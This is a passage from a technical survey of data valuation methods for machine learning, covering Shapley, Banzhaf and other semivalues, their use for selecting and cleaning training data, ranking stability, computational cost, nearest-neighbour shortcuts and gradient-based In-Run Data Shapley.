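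Wang and colleagues show that no rule for comparing two training subsets using only Shapley values can guarantee better results than a coin toss. The rule's lowest probability of being right when the first subset is at least as good as the second, and its lowest probability of being right when the first is worse, add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves. Similar results hold for the leave-one-out and Banzhaf values. However, the theorem allows every conceivable utility function, including many that no learning algorithm would produce, so it doesn't show how often Shapley selection fails in practice.

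Wang and colleagues also describe two situations in which the selection is optimal. One is a dataset of k clean examples and some bad ones, in which replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility. Taking the k highest values then gives the best set of size k. The other is a utility function of the form

U(S) = f(w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the examples in S)

where each example has a fixed weight wᵢ and f never decreases. Here Shapley selection is optimal for every size. An example can't become redundant under such a function, because its weight stays the same whatever else is in the set.

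Their experiments with logistic regression, a simple classifier, support this. On clean datasets, the examples with the highest values did about as well as random subsets of the same size, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse, but much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When Wang and colleagues flipped a large share of the labels, Shapley selection matched or beat the best random subset. The evaluation used the same validation data as the values themselves, which should have favoured Shapley selection, so its failure on clean data is more convincing. These results explain why Data Shapley did so well in the 2019 tests with wrong labels.

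Developers could try to predict whether the method will work on their data. To do this, Wang and colleagues fit a function of the form above to the utilities they had already computed for the Shapley estimates. Over 200 versions of each dataset with different amounts of label noise, Shapley selection worked better when the fit was good. When the fit was bad, the results varied widely, so the test is better at identifying datasets where the method is safe to use than datasets where it will fail. They are less sure that the test works for comparing datasets from different fields.

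#### Replies

Chi and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion, that Shapley selection works when the utility function is close to a plain sum of fixed contributions from each example. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, accept that ranking examples by one value can fail, but argue that the values remain useful if developers combine them differently. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value φᵥ(i) of each training example i for each validation example v. This requires no extra training, because validation accuracy is already an average over these examples. It then builds a set M by repeatedly adding the training example that most increases

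Σ over v of −exp(−λ · sum of φᵥ(i) over i in M)

Because of the exponential, further help with a validation example counts for less if M already contains much that helps with it. Without the exponential, the method would, by linearity, again choose the examples with the highest ordinary Shapley values.

In the example with A, B and C, the values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the 20% of test cases that A and B help with, and 0, 0 and 1 for the 5% that C helps with. With λ = 3 and each group weighted by its share of the test cases, NASH picks A or B first. Adding the other copy would then raise the score by 0.035, while adding C would raise it by 0.048, so NASH picks C next. With λ below about 2.2, it would still pick both copies. The choice of λ therefore changes which examples are picked in this small example, although Tian and colleagues found that it made little difference in their experiments.

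The theory behind NASH assumes that if adding a training example to some subsets helps with a given validation example, adding it to other subsets never hurts, and vice versa. Tian and colleagues found few violations of this. They tested the method on several small datasets and on fine-tuning language models with up to 7 billion parameters (Llama-2-7B). NASH beat random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every selection size in their main comparison, and it stayed ahead when they added wrong labels. Ordinary Shapley selection also did fairly well on some of the fine-tuning tasks, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the uneven quality of the data. The selection step took under a minute to choose 10,000 of 20,000 examples. The main results are validation accuracies, which NASH is designed to maximise, so its advantage may be smaller on new data.

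## Banzhaf values and other ways to weight subsets

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight, and only the efficiency axiom requires this. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that developers who only want a ranking can drop efficiency and choose the weights themselves. The other three axioms (null player, symmetry and linearity) still restrict the choice to *semivalues*, which average an example's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on subset size. If Δₛ(i) is example i's average marginal contribution to subsets of s other examples, a semivalue has the form

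φ(i) = p₀Δ₀(i) + p₁Δ₁(i) + … + pₙ₋₁Δₙ₋₁(i)

where the weights p are not negative and sum to 1. The leave-one-out value puts all the weight on the last term, and the Shapley value sets every weight to 1/n.

The *Banzhaf value* gives every subset the same weight instead of every subset size:

φ(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

with the sum over all subsets S of the other examples. Lionel Penrose introduced it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964 to measure voting power. Since most subsets are of medium size, so is most of the weight. With 1,000 other examples, subsets of 469 to 531 examples get about 95% of the weight, compared with 6% under the Shapley value.

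*Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (Li and Yu, 2023) compares these values using a single procedure that can produce all of them. Each trial forms a subset by including every example other than i independently with probability w, then adds example i and records the change in utility. The average change is the *w-weighted Banzhaf value*, which equals the Banzhaf value when w = 0.5 and the leave-one-out value when w = 1. Drawing w uniformly between 0 and 1 before each trial gives the Shapley value. Kwon and Zou's *Beta Shapley* values instead draw w from a beta distribution with density proportional to w^(β−1)(1 − w)^(α−1). Beta(1, 1) gives the Shapley value, a larger α favours small subsets, and a larger β moves the result toward leave-one-out.

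The table applies five of these weightings to the earlier three-example game, in which A and B are identical.

| Semivalue | Weight on 0 others | On 1 other | On 2 others | Value of A, and of B | Value of C | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.0333 | 0.1033 | 0.1700 |
| Shapley | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.0917 | 0.1167 | 0.3000 |
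| Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0875 | 0.1125 | 0.2875 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.1533 | 0.1333 | 0.4400 |

A's Banzhaf value is the average of its contributions to the four subsets of B and C. A adds 0.20 to the empty set, 0.15 to C, and nothing to the two subsets that contain B, so the average is 0.0875. The three Banzhaf values sum to 0.2875, but the data raised accuracy by 0.30, so they don't satisfy efficiency. The choice of weights can also change the ranking. Beta(4, 1) ranks A above C because A alone raises accuracy more than C alone.

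### Copies under the Banzhaf value

The two copies together get 0.175, which is exactly what A had before its owner submitted B. This holds for any copy that adds nothing to a set containing the original:

1. Half of the subsets of the other examples contain the copy, and the original adds nothing to them. The other half are the subsets that existed before, so the original's value is cut in half.
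2. By symmetry the copy gets the same value, and the two halves add up to the old value.

With m identical examples, each one contributes only when the other m − 1 are absent, so the owner's total is m/2ᵐ⁻¹ times the original value. That total is three quarters of the original value for three examples and half for four. For other values of w the factor is m(1 − w)ᵐ⁻¹, so adding one copy increases the owner's total whenever w is below 0.5, and nearly doubles it at w = 0.05.

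The other owner isn't fully protected. C's Banzhaf value was 0.125 before the copying and is 0.1125 after it.

### Two reasons to change the weights

Kwon and Zou wanted more weight on small subsets because adding one example to a large set changes the model very little. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the examples in several 200-example classification datasets, then plotted the average marginal contribution of correctly and wrongly labeled examples at each subset size. The two groups differed clearly in small subsets. Above 150 examples, the groups' confidence bands overlapped on every dataset, so the Shapley value puts part of its weight on subset sizes where marginal contributions don't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

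Wang and Jia were concerned with a different problem, that randomness in training can change the order of the values. Kwon and Zou avoided it by using a deterministic training method. In the CIFAR-10 experiment where leave-one-out rankings were almost unrelated between runs, Shapley rankings were little more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.038, while Banzhaf rankings reached 0.856.

Some of this difference probably comes from how Wang and Jia estimated the values. For each method, they sampled 50,000 subsets of a 2,000-image dataset. For the Shapley value, they used random orders of arrival, which left only about 25 marginal contributions to average for each image. The Banzhaf estimator, covered in the section on costs, uses every sampled subset for every image, so the noise averages out over thousands of models. They acknowledge that their stability results depend on the estimators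 as well as the values.

### The safety margin

Wang and Jia's theoretical argument doesn't depend on an estimator. They define a *safety margin*, the size of the smallest noise that can reverse a ranking. "Safety" here refers only to the stability of rankings, not to whether a model behaves harmfully.

The definition treats the utilities of all 2ⁿ subsets as a list of numbers, and noise as a second list added to it. The size of the noise is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Because the slightest noise could swap two examples that are almost equally good, the definition considers only pairs with a clear difference. At every subset size, adding example i instead of example j must give a utility at least τ higher on average. The safety margin is the length of the shortest noise that puts j level with or above i, for the worst such pair and the worst utility function.

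The leave-one-out value compares i and j using only two utilities, those of the full set without i and the full set without j. Shifting each by τ/2 toward the other can remove the difference. The Banzhaf value compares i and j using all subsets that contain exactly one of them, which are half of all subsets, and the smallest noise that removes the difference shifts the utility of every one of these subsets by τ/2. The Shapley value uses the same subsets but gives far more weight to each subset that is very small or nearly complete, so noise concentrated on those subsets can have a larger effect.

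The proof makes this precise. Let f(S) be the weight that a semivalue puts on subset S when it compares i with j. The difference between the two examples is at least τ · Σf(S), while noise of a given length can shift the comparison by an amount proportional to √(Σf(S)²). The margin is therefore proportional to

Σf(S) / √(Σf(S)²)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that this ratio is largest when all the weights f(S) are equal, as they are for the Banzhaf value, so no semivalue has a larger margin. Weights that alternate between odd and even subset sizes can tie with it, but Wang and Jia see no natural reason to use them.

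With n examples, the published margins are τ for leave-one-out and τ · 2^(n/2−1) for the Banzhaf value. With 20 examples, the Banzhaf margin is 512τ and the Shapley margin is about 13τ. With three examples, theShapley and Banzhaf values have the same margin. All of these figures seem too large by a factor of √2, since two shifts of τ/2 have a combined length of τ/√2, but the factor is the same for every semivalue, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

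The guarantee is weaker than its exponential growth suggests, because the number of utilities also grows exponentially. However large n is, noise can still reverse a ranking by shifting half of the utilities by τ/2. In a training set of 2,000 images, exchanging one image for another probably changes average accuracy by much less than changing the random seed does, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about the ranking. The theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the worst possible noise, which Wang and Jia list as a limitation. Banzhaf values can still be stable in practice because ordinary training noise raises some utilities and lowers others, and these errors mostly cancel in the average.

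### Tests on 13 datasets

To test whether the values are useful, Wang and Jia also trained small neural networks on 13 classification datasets of 200 to 2,000 examples and compared Banzhaf values with leave-one-out, Shapley and four versions of Beta Shapley. The comparison omits Beta Shapley on the four largest datasets because its estimator became numerically unstable.

In the first test, training gave more weight to examples with higher values. Banzhaf values gave the best or tied-for-best accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets. The improvement over equal weights ranged from 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and several leads over the next-best semivalue were within the standard error.

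In the second test, the researchers gave 10% of the examples wrong labels and marked the 10% with the lowest values as suspects. They scored the result by F1, which here is essentially the share of suspects that had wrong labels, so random guessing would score about 0.10. The results don't clearly support Wang and Jia's claim that Banzhaf values performed best overall. Another semivalue scored highest on 7 of the 13 datasets. On a set of fraud records, for instance, Shapley values scored 0.65 and Banzhaf values 0.47. Shapley values averaged 0.35 across all 13 datasets, compared with 0.33 for Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values did best on three of the four largest datasets, though with scores of only 0.19 to 0.22.

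### Weighted Banzhaf values

Li and Yu replaced the worst-case adversary with a specific model of noise. In their model, each example has two random factors, one for subsets that contain it and one for subsets that don't, and the noise in a subset's utility is the product of the n factors that apply. Let a be the variance of the factor for an absent example, b the variance for a present one, and c their covariance. If c is smaller than both a and b, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

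w = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

"Most robust" means that the largest possible uncertainty in the values, measured by entropy, is as small as possible. If a = b, the formula gives w = 0.5, the ordinary Banzhaf value. If a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0, small subsets are noisier and the best w rises to 0.75, which shifts weight toward larger subsets.

Real training noise may not have this product form, and Li and Yu call the model idealised. They could fit it only to tiny problems of ten training examples, where the fit gave w = 0.53 for two datasets, very close to the ordinary Banzhaf value's w = 0.5.

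They then ran larger experiments without relying on the model. The training sets had 1,000 or 2,000 examples, 20% of them with wrong labels, and they trained each model with a single pass over the data. They tried 21 values of w and measured stability as the average rank correlation between ten runs with different seeds. Random guessing would now score about 0.20 at finding wrong labels. The table shows four of the 20 datasets they list.

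| Dataset | Most stable w | Its stability | Banzhaf | Shapley | Best w for wrong labels | Its F1 | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.229 |
| letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 | 0.05 | 0.552 | 0.467 | 0.336 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.256 | 0.05 | 0.609 | 0.346 | 0.412 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.10 | 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.321 |

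The ordinary Banzhaf value was much more stable than the Shapley value on all 20 datasets, but it was the most stable choice on only one and the best at finding wrong labels on only one. Li and Yu conclude that no semivalue is best everywhere. Their comparison somewhat favours the weighted values, because they picked the best w for each dataset after seeing the results, and a developer wouldn't know it in advance.

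For detecting wrong labels, a w of 0.05 worked best on 13 of the 20 datasets. With 1,000 training examples, this means adding each example to sets of about 50 others, which fits Kwon and Zou's finding that small subsets separate good labels from bad ones. Beta(16, 1), which also favours small subsets, beat the ordinary Banzhaf value on seven datasets.

The most stable weighting usually differed from the one that found the most wrong labels. On 2dplanes, the best w was 0.80 for stability and 0.05 for finding wrong labels. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a fixed list of arbitrary numbers would give the same ranking in every run.

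### When the utility function changes

The choice of utility function can also make rankings unstable, as random seeds do. Diehl and Wilson found that Banzhaf rankings were very stable when they changed the treatment of small subsets, as expected, since Banzhaf values give those subsets little weight. But when they changed how performance translates into utility, or how heavily they penalized different errors relative to each other, Banzhaf rankings shifted about as much as Shapley rankings. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), however, reports that Banzhaf values were consistently more robust than Shapley and Beta(4, 1) values. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since robustness to one set of alternative utilities doesn't imply robustness to another.

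These comparisons between weightings come from small classifiers. For language models, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a way to reconstruct subset utilities that works with any semivalue's weights, so developers of these models also have to choose a weighting.

### Payment, cleaning and stable rankings

The Shapley value has the clearest justification for dividing a fixed sum of money, because it is the only semivalue whose payments always add up to exactly what the data earned. In the three-example game, a market using Beta(4, 1) would owe 0.44 for a gain of 0.30. Rozemberczki and colleagues rule this out by definition, since they require that total payments not exceed what the whole group earns.

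A market could rescale Banzhaf values so that they add up to the gain. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. But rescaling brings back the reward for copying. In the three-example game, the two copies together would get 0.175/0.2875 of the 0.30, or about 0.183, almost exactly what they get under the Shapley value. Rescaling also breaks linearity, because the scaling factor depends on the utility function, so a market could no longer calculate payments separately for each application and add them up.

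Banzhaf values have a stronger advantage against sellers who submit junk. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that takes a vote among the five training examples closest to a test case. They added a cluster of randomly labelled points far from the test cases. A distant point can affect the vote only if a subset contains fewer than five closer ones, which is common among very small subsets but rare among all subsets. The junk got Banzhaf values of zero and the original data kept its Banzhaf values, but its total Shapley value fell by more than 25%. The junk's Banzhaf values would still be zero after rescaling. The demonstration uses a single toy dataset, and junk placed close to the test cases could do more harm.

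For cleaning data, where the sum of the values doesn't matter, weightings that favour small subsets have the best record at finding wrong labels. A developer could choose among them by deliberately mislabelling a few examples and seeing which weighting ranks those examples lowest. These weightings would be a bad basis for payment, since they reward copying even more than the Shapley value does.

The ordinary Banzhaf value is a reasonable default if the main concern is keeping rankings stable when the random seed changes. Developers with enough compute for repeated runs could measure whether another w is more stable on their data. However, the Banzhaf value doesn't prevent redundant selections. In the earlier case where two identical examples have the highest Shapley values, the Banzhaf values are the same as the Shapley values, so picking the top two still returns both copies.

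## What it costs to compute these values

Computing exact Shapley or Banzhaf values for n domains or examples requires a model for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, including an untrained model for the empty subset. Ten domains require 1,024 models, which is feasible if the models are small. The 24 web topics of Olmo 3 would require 16.8 million, and for 1,000 examples the number of models has 302 digits.

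A better algorithm is unlikely to make exact computation practical in general. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1994 proof that computing either value is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Developers therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets, or switch to a simpler model for which a shortcut exists.

### Permutation sampling

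The Shapley value of an example is its average credit over all orders in which the examples can be added to the training set. Permutation sampling estimates this average from a random sample of orders, retraining the model after each addition. For n examples, each order takes n trainings and gives one credit per example. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 orders, that is a million trainings, which would take 12 days on one machine at one second each, or almost two years at one minute each.

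The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Rozemberczki and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the error of a single estimate. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, all n estimates are within ε of the exact values with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of orders reaches

(2/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

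For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, 1,000 orders guarantee an accuracy of only ±0.15. This is too loose to be useful, because the values add up to at most 1 and so average at most 0.001. Actual errors are usually much smaller because most credits are tiny. If an example's credits have a standard deviation of 0.01, its estimate after 1,000 orders has a standard error of about 0.0003. That may be enough to spot the most harmful examples, but not to rank typical ones.

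Rozemberczki and colleagues describe several ways to estimate the values more accurately with the same number of training runs. The simplest is to follow each random order with its reverse, so that examples early in one are late in the other. In the earlier three-example game, A's credit in a single order ranged from 0 to 0.20. Its average over an order and the reverse is always 0.10 or 0.075, close to the exact value of 0.092.

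### Stopping each pass early

Once a model has a lot of data, one more example changes it very little. Ghorbani and Zou's truncated version therefore ends a pass once the current utility is within a chosen tolerance of the full dataset's utility, and gives the remaining examples in that order zero credit. If accuracy levels off after 100 of the 1,000 examples, the number of trainings falls from a million to about 100,000.

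Stopping early saves computation but biases the values, and averaging over more orders doesn't remove the bias. In any single order, the missing credits add up to less than the tolerance, so the total of all the values stays nearly right. Individual values can be off by more, because missing gains and losses can cancel in the total. Late in an order, a good example may raise accuracy slightly and a mislabelled one may lower it slightly, but both get zero.

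Liu, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Data valuation*, derive a bound that separates this bias from sampling error. They study a generalised Shapley value for cases where the order of the data affects utility, with the ordinary Shapley value as a special case. Suppose that every pass stops after position k, and let b be the resulting bias for one example. For any ε larger than b, the probability of an error of at least ε is at most

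Σ over positions j = 1 to k of 2 · exp(−2mⱼ(ε − b)²/(k²r²))

Here mⱼ is the number of sampled orders that have the example in position j, and r is the largest range of credits at any of the first k positions. Sampling more orders moves the sum towards zero, but the error bound never falls below b.

Stopping at a fixed position k also changes the weighting. Up to a constant factor, it gives equal weight to all subset sizes below k and no weight to larger ones. Kwon and Zou found that only the smaller subsets separated good labels from bad, so truncation may well do no harm for finding wrong labels.

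### Reusing every model for every example

In permutation sampling, each trained model contributes to the credits of at most two examples, the one just added and the next one. Wang and Jia found a way to estimate Banzhaf values in which every model counts towards every example's value, which they call *maximum sample reuse*. Draw m random subsets, including each example with probability 1/2, and train one model on each. The estimate for example i is then

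(average utility of the subsets with i) − (average utility of the subsets without i)

In the three-example game, the four subsets with A have an average utility of 0.75, and the four without it have an average of 0.6625. A's exact Banzhaf value is the difference, 0.0875. Grouping the same eight utilities by whether the subset contains C gives C's exact value, 0.7625 − 0.65 = 0.1125.

The table compares how many trained models are enough to guarantee an error of at most ε for all examples. The last two columns use ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

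| Method | Trained models | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling (Shapley) | n · (2/ε²) · ln(2n/δ) | 2.1 million | 26 million |
| Maximum sample reuse (Banzhaf) | (32/ε²) · ln(5n/δ) | 37,000 | 44,000 |

The second bound hardly grows with n for a fixed ε, but values shrink as the dataset grows. Telling typical examples apart therefore requires ε to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the number of models then grows faster than n². Training a language model even once also takes a lot of compute. Training the 30-million-parameter Olmix proxy 50,000 times would take about 45 times as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter target run.

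Reuse also adds noise. Permutation sampling compares two models whose training data differ by one example, so the effects of all the other examples mostly cancel. Maximum sample reuse compares averages over unrelated subsets, where these effects cancel only as the number of subsets grows. For the same number of models, reuse is more precise if n times the variance of a single marginal contribution exceeds four times the variance of utility across random subsets. This is likely when training is random and n is large, because every marginal contribution then contains the noise of two training runs.

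Wang and Jia tested the estimator on an artificial dataset of 10 examples, small enough to compute the exact values. Its error fell much faster than the error of a simpler estimator that draws separate subsets for each example. On the MNIST digits, the Banzhaf ranking stabilized sooner than Shapley rankings from two other estimators. The agreement between Banzhaf rankings in their CIFAR-10 experiment is weaker evidence of accuracy, because runs that differ only in the random seed don't show how much error came from the choice of subsets.

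#### Why the trick fails for Shapley values

Maximum sample reuse can estimate every example's value from the same random subsets because each example is included independently of the others. The subsets that contain example i therefore differ, on average, from those that don't only in i. This is also true when the probability of including each example is some w other than 1/2, so the method also works for weighted Banzhaf values.

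The Shapley value of example i requires subsets that contain i, with every size from 1 to n equally likely, and subsets that don't, with every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely. Suppose we draw subsets of size s with probability qₛ. A random subset of size s contains i with probability s/n and omits it with probability (n − s)/n, so the first condition requires qₛ to be proportional to 1/s and the second requires it to be proportional to 1/(n − s). No choice of qₛ satisfies both when there are three or more examples.

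Developers could estimate Shapley values from the Banzhaf subsets by weighting the utilities to correct for the subsets' sizes. With 1,000 examples, however, the weights would range from about 0.04 for medium-sized subsets to more than 10²⁹⁷ for a subset with one example, which the sample would almost certainly never include. Other estimators do reuse models for Shapley values. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe one that fits a weighted regression to the utilities of sampled subsets and takes all the values from its coefficients.

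### An exact shortcut for nearest-neighbour classifiers

A *k-nearest-neighbour classifier* labels a new case by a vote among the k closest training examples. It needs no training, and each example's effect on the vote is easy to work out. Jia and colleagues used these properties in a second 2019 paper to compute exact Shapley values quickly.

Take one test case, and let the utility be the number of correct votes among the k nearest neighbours, divided by k. This is a *soft-label* utility, because it gives partial credit when the vote goes wrong. Number the training examples from the nearest, 1, to the farthest, n, and let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. The method compares examples that are next to each other in this list:

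1. Add either i or i + 1 to a subset S of the other examples. The same members of S are closer to the test case either way. If there are k or more of them, the added example gets no vote and the choice makes no difference. Otherwise it gets a vote, and the two utilities differ by (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/k.
2. The two Shapley values therefore differ by (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/k times the probability that S contains fewer than k of the i − 1 closer examples. Under the Shapley weights, S is equally likely to contain any number of them from 0 to i − 1, so this probability is min(k, i)/i.
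3. The farthest example gets a vote only if fewer than k others arrive before it. This has probability k/n, so its value is cₙ/n.

Starting from the farthest example, a single pass gives all the values:

φ(n) = cₙ/n

φ(i) = φ(i + 1) + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/k · min(k, i)/i

Suppose k = 2 and the labels of four examples, from nearest to farthest, are right, wrong, right and wrong. Working backwards, the values are 0 for the fourth example, 1/3 for the third, −1/6 for the second and 1/3 for the first. They add up to 1/2, the utility of the full set, in which one of the two votes is correct. The second example has a negative value because it can take a vote away from the third.

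Sorting the examples by distance takes about n · log n steps and the pass takes only n, so sorting accounts for most of the running time. To value examples against a whole test set, developers repeat the procedure for each test case and average the results, which linearity allows.

#### Banzhaf values by counting

The recursion breaks down with a *hard-label* utility, which is 1 if the vote comes out right and 0 otherwise, because the effect of one vote then depends on all the others. Zhang and colleagues published an exact method for this case in May 2026. With two classes, an example's Banzhaf value is the number of subsets in which its vote would change the result, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, with a minus sign if its label is wrong. They count these subsets without listing them:

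1. Sort the examples by distance. Starting from the nearest, build a table of how many subsets there are of each size and vote margin. Each new example is either in a subset or not, so each table follows from the previous one by addition.
2. Build similar tables starting from the farthest example. These also record whether the last vote counted is right or wrong, because a closer example would displace that vote.
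3. For each example, combine the table for closer examples with the one for farther examples, and add up the combinations in which its vote is decisive.

This takes on the order of nk² steps per test case. If closer neighbours have more weight in the vote, it takes Wkn² steps, where W is the largest possible total weight of k votes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the weighted problem is #P-hard, so they keep W small by rounding weights to 128 levels. The fastest earlier method for the corresponding Shapley values takes k times as many steps.

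Each program had 10 hours to value the training examples for a single test case, with k = 5. The program that checked every subset failed at 30 examples. The weighted algorithm could handle 10,000 examples and the unweighted one a million, while the exact hard-label Shapley methods couldn't finish with 10,000. The unweighted algorithm's running time grew slightly faster than linearly with the number of examples because its counts become enormous integers, so the soft-label Shapley method scales even better. Sampling subsets was 25 times faster than the weighted algorithm when an error of about 2% of the largest value was allowed.

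Soft-label values are faster to compute and were also better at finding wrong labels. When 5% of the training examples had wrong labels, soft-label Shapley values had an F1 score of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on MNIST, compared with 0.09 and 0.21 for unweighted hard-label Banzhaf values. But flipping the labels of the examples with the lowest hard-label values raised accuracy more than flipping those with the lowest soft-label values, because the labels it changed were more often decisive. Soft-label values are therefore better for finding as many errors as possible, and hard-label values are better for choosing which errors an expert should check first.

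### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers often apply these methods to a simple model trained on *frozen features*, lists of numbers that an existing network produces from each example. Ghorbani and Zou retrained only the top layer of an image classifier, already trained on the ImageNet collection, on 1,000 pictures of dogs and fish. When they added visual noise to 10% of the pictures, the values of those pictures fell relative to the clean ones, and fell further as the noise increased. Zhang and colleagues used a different image network to produce features for their nearest-neighbour classifier.

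Such values measure how much an example helps a simple classifier, given the features the network has already learned. They can't measure how training the whole network on the example would change those features. This is a serious gap for pretraining data, because a language model learns its features during pretraining. Wang and Jia point out that even exact nearest-neighbour values are biased estimates of another model's Shapley values. The gradient methods in the next section follow the training of the actual model.

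Valuing groups of examples reduces n instead of simplifying the model. Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 health centres that supplied the UK Biobank records, using up to 12,838 patients for each disease. With 1,000 orders, valuing 22 centres takes at most 22,000 trainings, while valuing 12,838 patients individually takes up to 12.8 million. One centre, Nottingham, had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but diagnosed and healthy patients in Nottingham didn't differ significantly in age.

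A group's value measures what the whole group adds to various combinations of the other groups. This is the right quantity for deciding whether to license a dataset, but it doesn't identify harmful records within the dataset. A domain's value also doesn't determine its best share of a mixture, because the comparisons include either all of the domain or none of it. Valuing 24 web topics using 1,000 orders would take up to 24,000 training runs, while Olmix needed only 75 proxy models to choose proportions.

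*Learning-free scores* don't require training a model. Wang and Jia list several, including one based on a dataset's variety and one based on how far its distribution is from the true one. Another, LAVA, estimates how the distance between the training and test data would change if an example had more weight. These scores measure properties of the data, not its effect on a model, much like the resemblance score that the Olmo 3 team used to filter web pages. LAVA's results were inconsistent in Zhang and colleagues' tests, with an F1 score for finding wrong labels of 0.30 on CIFAR-10 but 0.09 or less on several other datasets, where random guessing did about as well. Learning-free scores are therefore best for a first pass over datasets too large for other methods.

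The table summarises the costs, where T is the number of orders, m the number of subsets and g the number of groups. Running times for nearest neighbours are per test case. The last column gives the largest experiments reported above, which are not hard limits.

| Method | Models trained | How the cost grows | Largest practical scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values, any model | 2ⁿ | Exponentially | About 10 examples or domains |
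| Permutation sampling | T · n | (n/ε²) · log(n/δ) | About 2,000 examples, with few orders |
| Truncated sampling | Up to T · n | As above or less, with a bias | About 3,000 examples, small models |
| Maximum sample reuse (Banzhaf) | m | (1/ε²) · log(n/δ) | 2,000 examples with 50,000 models |
| Group values by permutation sampling | Up to T · g | (g/ε²) · log(g/δ) | 22 groups with thousands of patients |
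| Nearest-neighbour Shapley, soft-label | None | n · log n | More than 1 million examples |
| Nearest-neighbour Banzhaf, unweighted | None | nk² | 1 million examples in 10 hours |
| Nearest-neighbour Banzhaf, weighted | None | Wkn² | 10,000 examples in 10 hours |
| Learning-free scores | None | Depends on the score | Several thousand examples in the LAVA tests |

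## Estimating value from gradients

Gradients make it possible to value examples for the actual model instead of a simpler substitute, often from a single training run.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of its validation loss is (1, 2), and the learning rate, which scales every training step, is 0.1. Training on an example with gradient (0.5, 1) moves the parameters by −0.1 times that gradient, so the validation loss changes by about

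−0.1 · (1 · 0.5 + 2 · 1) = −0.25

Training on an example with gradient (−1, 0) raises the validation loss by 0.10. The expression in brackets is the *dot product* of the two gradients, which DoGE also calculates for whole domains. An example lowers the validation loss if its gradient points broadly the same way as the validation gradient. The estimate is *first-order*, meaning that it treats the loss as changing at a constant rate over the whole step, so it is accurate only for small steps.

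TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues, 2020) adds up these estimates over training. In its ideal form, it adds a term for an example each time that example appears in a batch. The practical version used only a few saved checkpoints and the last layer of the network, because computing a separate gradient for every example at every step took too much computation. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to compute the ideal form during ordinary training and showed that it is a kind of Shapley value.

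### In-Run Data Shapley

Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, values examples separately for each update and then adds up the results:

1. Define a utility for one update. At step t, training uses a batch of examples Bₜ. For any subset S of the batch, let Uₜ(S) be the amount by which the validation loss would fall if the update used only the examples in S.
2. Approximate this utility with a *Taylor expansion*, which describes a function near a point by its slope and curvature. Let v be the validation gradient, g(z) the gradient of example z, G(S) the sum of the gradients in S, and η the learning rate. H is the *Hessian* of the validation loss, a table of how fast each entry of its gradient changes as each parameter changes. Then Uₜ(S) ≈ η · v·G(S) − (η²/2) · G(S)·H·G(S).
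3. Find the Shapley values of the approximate utility. The first term is a plain sum over examples, so each example's marginal contribution is the same whatever else is in the subset. The second term also contains interactions between pairs of examples, and the Shapley value splits each interaction equally between the two.
4. Add the values from all steps, which linearity allows. A step counts only for the examples in its batch.

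The first-order value of example z for step t is therefore

φₜ(z) = η · v·g(z)

and the second-order value is

φₜ(z) = η · v·g(z) − (η²/2) · g(z)·H·G(Bₜ)

The published formulas have the opposite sign because they use the change in loss instead of the reduction. Calculating the values doesn't require enumerating subsets, and they add up to the total reduction in validation loss, apart from the approximation error.

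The second-order term lowers the value of redundant examples. In the two-parameter model, suppose the validation loss has a curvature of 10 in both directions. If the example with gradient (0.5, 1) is alone in its batch, its value is 0.25 − 0.0625, or 0.1875. If the batch also contains a copy, each has a value of 0.125. But the formula includes interactions only within a batch, and copies in a large corpus usually land in different batches. The second-order term then doesn't account for the duplication, although the later copy may have a lower value because the model has already learned from the first.

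#### Dot products without stored gradients

Storing a separate gradient for every example in a batch takes a lot of memory, and computing the gradients one at a time is slower than processing the whole batch together. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid both problems with a technique they call the *ghost dot-product*.

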